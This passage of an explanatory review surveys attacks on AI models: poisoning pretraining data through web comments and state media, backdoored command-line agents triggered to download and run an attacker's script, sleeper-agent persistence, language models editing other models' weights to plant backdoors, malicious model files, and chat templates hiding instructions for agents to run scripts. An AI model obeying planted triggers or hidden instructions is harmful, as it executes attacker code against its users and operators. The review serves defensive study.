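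Maintainers could reduce both problems. For six of the image datasets, they added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes at all, so that users can discard altered images. But checking hashes also excludes images that a website has merely resized. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order or holding back each snapshot while moderators make corrections.

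They also checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already bought domains for this purpose. They found one suspicious domain, which a reseller was using to show advertisements.

### From a comment box to the training corpus

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and an outsider cannot know in advance which of those pages a developer will use. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues studied this larger target in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, asking how often text that a stranger posts in a website's comment section would reach a training corpus.

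They split the journey into steps and multiplied the probabilities:

chance of inclusion = chance that the page takes comments × chance that the comment survives text extraction × chance that the page passes the filters

For the first step, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl collection and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. Posting on real sites could have harmed the sites' users, so they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with their own text (question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words) and ran the altered pages through the tools that prepare Dolma 3.

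Text extraction, which keeps a page's main content and discards menus and other surrounding material, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The pages then went through three filters: one applies simple rules about length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites, another keeps only English text, and the last scores the quality of the writing. Together the filters passed 5.5% of the pages, so the overall rate for the whole process is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

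Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their gibberish backdoor. Dividing 250 by 0.13% (before rounding) gives roughly 190,000 pages that an attacker would have to try. The table shows what happens to those pages at each step of the chain.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
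| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Most attempts would fail immediately because the page has nowhere to comment, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 times. Graf and colleagues think automated posting software could do this.

The estimate of 190,000 pages is rough, and the real number is probably higher. The researchers detected comment sections in archived pages, which do not show whether the site would have accepted a comment. In a separate and larger sample, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment sections, about 23%, took posts without an account. If the same share held in the first sample and the attacker had no accounts, the number of pages to try would rise to about 820,000. Spam filters and human moderators would raise it further, as would the chance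 that no crawler returns after the comment is posted, since Common Crawl had already collected every page in the sample.

But the estimate is for an attacker who picks pages blindly. One who could recognise suitable pages in advance would waste fewer attempts. Commercial developers also use their own crawlers and filters, which may let through more or less planted text than those in the study.

A surviving comment is also much shorter than the poisoned documents in the earlier experiment, which averaged nearly 1,700 tokens. A comment of 37.5 words is perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 comments would supply about a thirtieth as much text as 250 of those documents, and each comment would be surrounded by a page about something else. Neither group tested whether 250 comments would be enough to create a backdoor.

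Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067%. The comparison is loose, because 0.13% is a share of the pages an attacker tries, while 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering.

The wording of a comment seems to make little difference to whether it passes the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from 5.5%. Having a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, did not significantly improve survival either. A likely reason is that the filters assess the whole page, most of which the attacker did not write. This prevents an attacker from getting a comment through by rewording it, but it also means that the filters are not designed to detect poison.

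Wording does matter if the developer has a language model paraphrase web text before training, as some do to improve its quality. When Graf and colleagues paraphrased pages that had passed the filters, random characters like those used in gibberish attacks survived in 1.2% of documents. In a test of poison meant to get around safety training, the trigger survived in 6.7%. A plain claim that one company is better than its rival survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing would therefore remove most backdoors that depend on an exact string but leave most of the propaganda.

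Advertising failed as another way to plant text, although anyone with a budget can place material on thousands of sites without dealing with their owners. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that fetch advertisements, so 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders.

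They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the advertisements now appeared, but 75.9% of the slots held frames that the browser isolates from the rest of the page, so text extraction could not reach them. Another 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. About two thirds of that text consisted of links that Google generates when it has no advertisement to show, and the rest was stray program code.

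### What a small bias does to a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models to test whether this kind of poison has any effect once it is in the corpus. They wrote short passages that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus, and mixed them into the pretraining data of five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used no trigger because they wanted a general preference that would show in ordinary answers.

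The test gave each model two versions of a sentence with the company names swapped and recorded which one the model assigned a higher probability. An unpoisoned model with 1.3 billion parameters favored the attacker's company 52.5% of the time, close to chance. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the share rose to 71.5%.

After fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples, the poisoned 1.3-billion-parameter model fell to 54.0%, against 51.3% for an unpoisoned model with the same fine-tuning. The effect fell less in the smallest model, from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4, so that model kept about 40% of the bias, while the largest kept about 14%.

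Before fine-tuning, the effect of the lowest dose, 0.001%, grew with model size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Larger models trained on proportionately more text, so at this dose the largest model's data contained about 520,000 poisoned tokens and the smallest's about 26,000. This is consistent with the amount of poison mattering more than its share. At 0.1%, the effect was about 19 points in nearly every model, perhaps because additional poison made little further difference.

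The poison that worked best after fine-tuning was also the easiest to spot because it contained labels such as "User" and "Assistant" or "Q" and "A". In the two largest models, passages without labels had almost no effect after fine-tuning (0.1 and −0.3 points). These differences are small for a test with 20 comparisons per pair of companies, so the ranking of the formats is uncertain.

### An agent that runs the attacker's command

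The agents that Hu and colleagues built in October 2026 had learned a much more harmful behaviour. These agents turn a user's request into a command for the computer to run. The trigger was meant to make them download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time without altering the model. The clean post-training consisted of example-based fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

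The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. In one, each document was a sample conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. In the other, each document was ordinary technical writing, such as a changelog or forum answer, that mentioned the rule as if it were a fact about how some system worked. The technical writing was far more effective. With the better of two triggers, it produced the 92.7% success rate mentioned earlier, compared with 3.2% for sample conversations with the same trigger.

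Hu and colleagues suggest that a sample conversation teaches the model a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite. They suggest that the model learns a stated fact as true, and that clean training would not be expected to correct it. They did not test this explanation directly. Whether or not it is right, the result is bad for developers who filter training data, because they can search for conversation labels much more easily than for a false sentence in a changelog.

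The choice of trigger mattered almost as much. The better trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type without any help from the attacker. It worked equally well with paths that did not appear in the poisoned data. The other trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as in a message or a log file. With this string, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of prompts.

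Counting a prompt as a hit if at least one of 32 tries succeeds makes an attack look stronger than it is on a single try. Per try, the agent issued the command 50.9% of the time with the everyday trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable, but the tries are not independent. If every prompt carried the same 1.8% risk, 32 tries would produce a hit on about 44% of prompts. The measured rate was 10.5%, which implies that the rare trigger works fairly often on a minority of prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

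Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks when pretrained with poisoned data and 58.3% when pretrained without it. After post-training, the poisoned models chose the right command name on 67.2% of clean tasks, compared with 64.6% for an unpoisoned model. They never issued the attacker's command on the standard command-line test, and did so in at most 0.06% of samples on prompts identical to the attack except for the missing trigger.

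A test straight after pretraining could have missed the backdoor even if the testers knew the trigger. At that stage, the 4-billion-parameter models responded to the everyday trigger on 30.2% of prompts on average, but the rate in single training runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. After fine-tuning, the average was 92.0%. A freshly pretrained model has not yet learned to hold a conversation or issue commands. Clean fine-tuning taught it both skills, which also enabled it to carry out the planted behaviour.

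These results all used a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents. The lowest dose, which gave the 1.4% success rate mentioned earlier, was 2,500 documents. Hu and colleagues assumed that the documents were already in the corpus. If 0.13% of comments are included, an attacker would have to try about 1.9 million pages to get 2,500 documents in, and about 370 million to get 500,000 in. A well-organised campaign could conceivably manage the first, but the second is hard to imagine, at least through comments. A state or company that publishes its own websites would face different odds.

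The experiment with fewer documents used only the rare trigger, so it is unknown how well the everyday trigger works at a realistic dose. That is probably the most useful number missing from this study. An agent's operator has another chance to stop the attack by checking commands before they run.

### Whether clean training washes a backdoor out

The best-known study of backdoor persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and then gave the models safety training. One backdoor made the model put security flaws into the code it wrote. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), this backdoor stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the model inserted flaws slightly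 more often afterwards, which Hubinger's group thought might be noise or a result of better coding ability.

The experiment did not show how an outsider could plant such a backdoor, since the researchers had full control of the models.

Zhan and colleagues tested whether backdoors in coding agents survive further training. They planted a backdoor in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters by fine-tuning, then trained the models further on programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer might. At first the backdoor worked on every triggered prompt. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning it worked on 8%, 20% and 7% of prompts respectively, and after reinforcement learning on 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, which placed the trigger at the earliest possible point, the backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each test used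 100 prompts, so this is a rise of only six prompts, and the researchers say they have not established whether such increases would recur.

Clean fine-tuning therefore removed most of the backdoor here, whereas it brought the backdoor out in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The starting points were different. Zhan and colleagues had trained their backdoor directly into a finished assistant, in the format the agent would use, so clean fine-tuning could only weaken it. Hu and colleagues started from a raw pretrained model that could not yet act as an agent. In both studies, the last stage, reinforcement learning on useful tasks, left the backdoor roughly as it was, probably because the developer's tasks never contained the trigger and so did not train the model to respond to it differently.

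Someone who supplies a finished model can first adjust it so that a backdoor better withstands later training, which an outsider who only adds web text to a pretraining corpus cannot do. When Zhan and colleagues adjusted their 7-billion-parameter model this way, the backdoor worked on 74% of prompts after fine-tuning, compared with 20% without the adjustment.

### Why the results on model size differ

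The pretraining studies measured different behaviours, gave larger models different doses, and took their measurements at different stages, which may explain why their results appear to contradict each other. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough whatever the size of the model. Graf and colleagues found that the effect of poison shrank in larger models, and Hu and colleagues found that it grew.

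| Study | Planted behaviour | Poison given to larger models | When measured | Effect in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | The same number of documents | After pretraining | About the same |
| Graf and colleagues | Preferring one company, without a trigger | The same share, so more text | After clean fine-tuning | Smaller |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a command after a trigger | The same number and the same share | After all post-training | Larger |

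At the higher doses, Graf and colleagues' models differed little before fine-tuning, so the shrinking happened during fine-tuning. Later training can change a preference that has no trigger, because each ordinary conversation affects how the model answers questions, and larger models may learn more from the same conversations. A triggered command is better protected because clean training data contains nothing about the trigger. Larger models may also be better at keeping a rare association through post-training, as Hu and colleagues suggest. Neither group planted a bias and a triggered command in the same set of models, which would separate these explanations.

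Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same text, which gave the smallest about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. Souly and colleagues kept the ratio at about 20. Some of the apparent effect of size in Hu and colleagues' comparison could come from the smaller models having more clean text relative to their capacity.

The largest model in these three studies had 13 billion parameters, and the two studies that disagree about the direction of the effect tested models only up to 1.3 billion and 4 billion. Commercial models are far larger. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, but say they lacked the computing power to confirm this.

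### Seeding outside the laboratory

People are already putting text online that seems meant for machines. The most discussed case is the Pravda network, a large group of Moscow-based websites that republish pro-Kremlin material and have no connection with the newspaper Pravda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in one year. Few people read them; The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

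The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" because it believes the network is filling the web with material so that language models will repeat it. Its researchers called this a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The caution is justified, since the evidence for the motive is mostly the volume of articles and the lack of readers. An automated operation that costs almost nothing could also keep running without readers because nobody has bothered to stop it.

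Material from the network turns up in chatbots' answers, whether or not that is the aim. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and found that they repeated the stories in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a small study, found little evidence of successful grooming. It concluded that chatbots cited Kremlin-linked sites when reliable sources had published little on the question. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found that the German version of the site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, but that chatbots named the network as a source in only 2 of 30 queries.

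The results depend heavily on the questions. NewsGuard started from stories that the Pravda network was known to spread, which makes a match more likely than a broader selection would. More importantly, an answer that cites a web page usually shows what the chatbot found in a live search, and is weak evidence of what the model learned in training. An operator can stop a chatbot from finding Pravda articles by blocking the site, but blocking it does not remove a claim from the model's weights.

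The direct evidence for the training route is thinner. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit that found the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl, along with further signs that language models had taken them in. Crawled text still has to get through extraction and filtering, where Graf and colleagues lost most of their pages, although a page devoted entirely to propaganda may fare differently from a page with a planted comment. Riddle adds that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, documented the systematic insertion of links to the network's sites into Wikipedia articles, which could help the sites in search results as well as in training data. No published study has shown that the network changed the behaviour of a commercial model through its training.

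The evidence is much better for state propaganda in general. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared CulturaX, an open training corpus, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated for its media. It found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

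They then gave Llama-2-13b, an open-weight model, extra pretraining on such articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. Commercial models showed a pattern consistent with training on the same material. When the researchers asked them about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and English, human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons.

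The experiment shows that state media can change a model, but the link to commercial models is indirect. Chinese and English text differ in many ways besides censorship, and the experiment's extra pretraining came at the end and used only state media articles, whereas a developer's corpus mixes such articles with trillions of other words. The researchers also found that commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from state media 3–10% of the time, which is hard to explain unless the phrases were in their training data. Those tests date from 2023 and 2024. When Messing, a co-author, later repeated them, newer models completed the phrases at substantially higher rates.

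The Chinese state wrote these articles for human readers, so this differs from deliberate poisoning. But a government could learn from the result and start writing for models, which would be easiest in languages with little other text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. Carlini and colleagues' finding about smaller Wikipedias also suggests this, and Graf and colleagues give a similar warning about planting text through comments.

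Some people plant altered data to protect their work from AI companies. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, makes small changes to an image that people don't notice but that mislead an image generator trained on it. A picture of a dog might teach the model something closer to a cat. Its developers reported that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the output for a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight image generator. The low number is consistent with the spam filter example, because a training set may contain billions of images but only a small number for any one subject, and the altered images are diluted only by those.

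The Chicago group tested Nightshade on models it had trained or fine-tuned itself, so the tests don't show that artists have damaged a commercial product. Later tools target crawlers instead of altering images. Nepenthes, for instance, traps a crawler in an endless series of generated pages, which the site's owner can fill with nonsense. This uses up the crawler's time, but the nonsense seems weak as poison, because quality filters exist to remove such text, and almost none of the random text survived Graf and colleagues' paraphrasing test.

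## How a finished model can be altered

An attacker who alters a finished model instead of poisoning its training data can test the result before anyone else sees it. The access they need depends on what they alter.

| What the attacker alters | What the attacker must control | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A copy of the model, and a name under which people will download it | A model that passes ordinary tests |
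| Code in or beside the model file | An account on a model hub, or a software package that people install | Often nothing unusual |
| The compressed version or the prompt template | The original release, or a converted copy | Clean tests before conversion, or odd text in the answers |
| The model in a computer's memory | A program running on the same graphics processor | Answers that suddenly become useless |

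### Rewriting the weights

With an open-weight model, an attacker can fine-tune in a backdoor, as Zhan and colleagues did with their coding agents, and upload the result.

A quicker method is weight editing, in which the attacker calculates a change to selected weights and writes it in without any training. Researchers developed it to correct factual errors in models. In 2023 Mithril Security, a French company, used it to make the open model GPT-J name the wrong person as the first on the moon. The company uploaded the edited copy to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of EleutherAI, GPT-J's developer. The copy scored almost as well as the original on a standard benchmark.

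BadEdit, published in 2024, applied the idea to backdoors. The attacker treats the trigger as a question and the wanted output as the fact to store, which takes only about 15 examples. The paper reported high success rates on models from GPT-2-XL to Llama-2-13B. When Li, Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on three newer models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, it succeeded at most 40% of the time, and in three of their six tests the success rate was at or near zero. They suspect that the effect of editing two early or middle layers fades as later layers process the signal. One of the models was right only about half the time on a two-way choice after the edit, no better than guessing, so its result means little.

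Two studies from November 2026 suggest that BadEdit's recipe was at fault and that newer models can still be edited. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general-purpose language model, edit a second model that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The backdoor was to make the second model call positive reviews negative when a particular symbol appeared in a particular place. They gave DeepSeek a plain-language description of the backdoor, a few hundred labelled reviews, and tools for inspecting and changing the second model's weights, but no formula or hint about where to edit.

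All 18 sessions, on three models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters, produced a working backdoor. On average, the backdoor worked on 99.2% of new positive reviews, and a session cost $1.74 in fees and took about 16 minutes on one consumer graphics card. In 17 sessions the editor settled on the final layer, where no later layer can dilute a change. This fits the explanation Li, Liu and colleagues proposed for BadEdit's failures. In one model, the editor planted the backdoor by changing a single neuron, which came to 6,144 numbers, or 0.0005% of the weights.

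The editor's first attempts also changed the model's judgement when the text contained only something resembling the trigger, raising its error rate by 25 to 55 percentage points. Testing and revision cut that increase to under 4 points. The edited models' scores on general benchmarks stayed within 1.7 points of the originals', so a user who ran those benchmarks would not have noticed the edit.

*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested whether five language models could plant backdoors by reading and editing another model's weights, without running that model or seeing any examples of its task. Only GPT-6 Astra planted a working backdoor in all three targets: a small classifier of handwritten digits, a larger image classifier, and a language model of 0.5 billion parameters that sorted news articles by topic. In one version of the news model, Astra changed 119,300 weights,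 or 0.02% of the total. The model then put all 1,710 test articles containing the trigger into the attacker's category, while its accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. Poisoned fine-tuning achieved the same success rate but changed 99.84% of the weights.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also one of these editors, failed on at least one target, although it succeeded in every session for Liu, Xu and colleagues. The targets and conditions differed, and being able to test each attempt probably helped it succeed.

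Every backdoor in these two studies changed a choice among a few labels, in a model of at most 3 billion parameters. Neither group tried to plant anything like the harmful command that Hu and colleagues' agents learned from poisoned text. Anyone able to change a model's weights could already have fine-tuned it, so editing mainly reduces the resources and skill an attack requires. Someone who has the original file can detect a small edit as easily as a large one by comparing the two files, which is why signing models is useful.

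Some altered models have no trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues describe work by Wen and colleagues on "privacy backdoors", in which the attacker adjusts the weights before release so that the model later reveals more about its owner's fine-tuning data. If the insurer built its assistant on such a model, the attacker could query the assistant and judge, more reliably than with a normal model, whether a particular claim was in the fine-tuning data. The attacker needs no access to the insurer's data or computers.

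Attackers can also share malicious adapters, small files of extra weights that users merge into a model they already trust. Checking the base model would not protect a user who then added a stranger's adapter.

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no test can detect with a realistic amount of computation. Their two main results differ in what the tester may look at.

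In one, the tester can only submit inputs and see outputs. The construction uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker takes any classifier f and adds a signature check:

f′(x) = the attacker's choice, if x contains a valid signature

f′(x) = f(x), otherwise

A tester can see a difference between f′ and f only by submitting an input with a valid signature, which the tester would have to forge. Suppose a random input has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of containing a valid signature. A tester who tried a billion billion inputs would have about three chances in 10²¹ of finding one. Accuracy tests won't reveal the difference either, because f′ and f agree on every input the tester is likely to try. Someone who has seen a few of the attacker's signed inputs still cannot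 sign new ones.

This result assumes that nobody can forge the signatures and that the tester cannot inspect the model's weights. The proof does not cover inspection, so someone who has the weights may be able to find the part of the network that checks signatures.

The other result holds even if the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. In random-feature learning, the first layer of the network is a fixed set of random numbers, and only the last layer is trained. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but secretly draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling these numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept.

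The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors exist, but not that every backdoor is undetectable. The backdoors in the poisoning and editing experiments did not use cryptography, so the proof does not rule out a good test that finds them. An outsider who plants text on web pages cannot build a signature check into someone else's model. The stronger result does not currently cover language models, because they learn all their layers from data.

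Cryptographic backdoors also have a practical drawback for the attacker. The trigger must contain a valid signature, which no employee will type by chance, so the attacker has to supply every triggering input. Hu and colleagues' most effective trigger, by contrast, was a file path that employees might type on their own. A defender might also disable a cryptographic backdoor without finding it, by making small random changes to each input. These changes should spoil the signature, though they would also reduce accuracy somewhat.

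The proof shows that a buyer cannot certify a stranger's model as free of backdoors by testing its answers alone, however many tests they run. The insurer therefore has a reason to care about who produced the model as well as how it performs.

### Model files that run code

Loading a model file can run an attacker's code before the model is used. Many developers have saved models with pickle, Python's standard method for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Some instructions import a named function and call it with given arguments, because complicated objects often need their own functions to reconstruct them. Pickle does not restrict these calls to harmless functions, so an attacker can include one that runs an operating-system command. The command runs with the victim's permissions as soon as the victim loads the file.

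*Models Are Codes* (2024) examined a copy of Hugging Face maintained by the Chinese company Ant Group. More than 55% of the models used pickle-based formats. In three months of scanning, the researchers found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset-loading scripts. Of the malicious models, 76 used pickle and 15 abused a feature of Keras, a machine-learning library, that lets developers store custom code as a layer of the network. According to *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), Hugging Face scans new uploads and flags unsafe pickle calls.

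Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes the danger by leaving out instructions. A header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the numbers themselves follow. A program that loads the file only copies numbers into memory. Other developers have tried to make pickle safer. Since January 2025, PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, has by default accepted only operations on an approved list. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a tool that works out from a library's source code which operations its models need and blocks the rest.

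None of these measures checks the weights. A backdoored model saved as safetensors loads without running any code but still misbehaves as the attacker intended. The format also doesn't protect someone who runs a script that came with the file.

The two kinds of attack can also be combined. In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated Sleepy Pickle, an attack in which code hidden in a pickle file changes the model as it loads. The victim's copy then behaves differently, although the attacker never published altered weights.

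### Theft through hubs and software packages

Most documented attacks through model hubs have aimed to steal passwords and money. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in one of the most popular repositories on Hugging Face (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The repository imitated Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI had released the month before to remove personal information from text, and copied its description almost word for word. Users who followed the repository's instructions ran a script that downloaded a data-stealing program on Windows.

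The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the stealer took screenshots and collected browser data, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. Investigators suspect that the attackers inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy, so the download count is an unreliable measure of the number of victims. They also found six more repositories with a similar script, several with names resembling those of well-known models. Hugging Face disabled the fake Privacy Filter repository.

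In late November 2026 the security company JFrog found a larger campaign that made little use of models. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the attackers used 175 accounts to create 3,501 demonstration pages on Hugging Face. The pages led visitors through GitHub to a fake download site with instructions to run a command that installed a password stealer. The attackers also created at least 201 model repositories, some empty.

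Software packages give attackers a similar opening, because developers install AI libraries by name and the installation can run code. On 29 January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous, somebody uploaded two packages with names similar to DeepSeek's to PyPI, the public index of Python software. The security company Positive Technologies discovered them and counted 222 downloads before they were removed. The packages collected the settings in which developers often keep access keys.

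In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular library for calling models from different companies. They had reportedly obtained its publishing credentials through an earlier attack on a security scanner the project used. The malicious code searched each machine for cloud credentials and other secrets. Checking the package's name would not have protected users, because the attackers used the library's real name.

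None of these attacks changed a model's answers, and unlike the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, none required breaking into the company itself. Criminals may prefer theft because a stolen password is valuable immediately, while an attacker profits from a backdoor only if the victim deploys the model and the attacker can then reach it or exploit its mistakes. People also look harder for password stealers, and security software recognises many of them. An altered model contains no such program, so the lack of reports of altered models is weak evidence that nobody is distributing them.

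### Changes made in packaging and conversion

The clearest public case of altered model behaviour came from a chat template, a short piece of code that is stored with a model and combines the system prompt, the user's messages and earlier answers into the single text that the model continues. Changing the template changes the input x in the earlier formula but not the weights θ, so comparing the weights would show no difference.

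A security researcher named Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. In the best-documented campaign, the attackers used GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers. They added a Windows program to the end of the file, after the weights, where software that runs the model does not read it. The safetensors specification rules this out by requiring the header to account for every byte of data. The attackers then altered the chat template so that the model would begin every answer with a command. If the user ran it, the command extracted and started the hidden program.

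HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reports that the attackers uploaded the first model on 14 November 2026 and another two days later, both advertised as having no content restrictions. The hidden program was in the files from the start, but nothing could launch it until the attackers changed the template on 26 November, so a user who inspected the template in the first week would have found nothing wrong.

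HeadTopics reports that loading the new template was enough to run the program. But according to the iXBT article, which explains the mechanism, conversation alone infected nobody, and users had to run the command themselves. Once running, the program stole passwords, recorded keystrokes and mined cryptocurrency.

Three other repositories had templates with hidden instructions telling AI agents that can run commands to download and run a script. Düzgün could not establish what the script did, and no report gives how many people or agents followed either set of instructions.

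An attacker can also hide a change in the weights that appears only after compression. A full-size model is often too large for an ordinary computer, so users reduce the precision of its weights, a process called quantization. If the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1, weights of 0.26, 0.30 and 0.34 all become 0.3, so many different full-precision models turn into the same compressed one. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Li, Liu and colleagues summarise, used this to build a model that behaved normally at full precision and maliciously once compressed. An insurer that tested only the original release of such a model would miss the malicious behaviour in the compressed version it deployed.

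Gloaguen and colleagues used the victim's own fine-tuning in the same way. While preparing the model, they repeatedly simulated a user's fine-tuning and adjusted the weights so that the planted behaviour would emerge after the user fine-tuned it. They planted advertising, excessive refusals and compliance with harmful requests, without knowing the user's data or settings. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, the method takes a lot of computation, was tested on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and worked much less well when the user's task conflicted with the planted behaviour. Both groups attacked models in the laboratory, and neither technique has a documented victim.

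### Faults in the computer's memory

An attacker can also damage a model after the victim has loaded an intact copy. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly reading one row can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until a bit changes from 0 to 1 or the reverse. Researchers had studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in the memory of ordinary processors for a decade before anyone produced it on a separate graphics card (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

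In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) altered a model stored in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. They assumed that the attacker and victim take turns on the same card, as some cloud services allow, and that the card's error correction is off. Their program first found weak cells in its own memory, then released that memory so that the victim's model would occupy it.

Which bit changes makes an enormous difference. In the 16-bit format that these models used, a positive weight is

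weight = 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

where five bits store E and ten bits store M. A weight of 0.1 has E = 11. Changing the highest bit of E from 0 to 1 adds 16 to it and multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.1 becomes about 6,550. That one number then swamps everything else in its layer. Changing the bits of M that the researchers could reach alters the weight by about 6% at most.

Across five image classifiers, a single flip of the highest bit of E reduced average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%, worse than guessing among the 1,000 categories. The researchers tried four bit flips. Two hit this bit, and the other two hit M and made almost no difference. They made 50 attempts per flip on each model, which took about half an hour, and reported the worst damage. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy nearly all the accuracy. They could not repeat the attack on models that store weights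 in 32 bits, because none of their flips landed on the equivalent bit.

A victim would notice this kind of damage quickly. Subtler changes require more precise control over which bits change. Coalson and colleagues found that changing at most 25 chosen bits can undo a language model's safety training, but an attacker using GPUHammer is limited to whichever weak memory cells the card happens to have.

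In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), from the same Toronto laboratory, gained that control by altering the card's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. Their program could then read and write anything on the card. They changed one branch instruction in an NVIDIA mathematics library that the victim's models relied on, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0%. This did not change the weights, so comparing them with the originals would not have detected the attack. They also copied a language model's weights out of memory and took over the host computer. The attack still assumed that error correction was off, which was the default at two cloud providers they examined.

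NVIDIA's main advice was to turn on error correction, which corrects any single changed bit in a small block of memory and detects two. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar had found that this slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then found a way to cause far more bit changes, by hitting the rows next to the target harder than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in protection.

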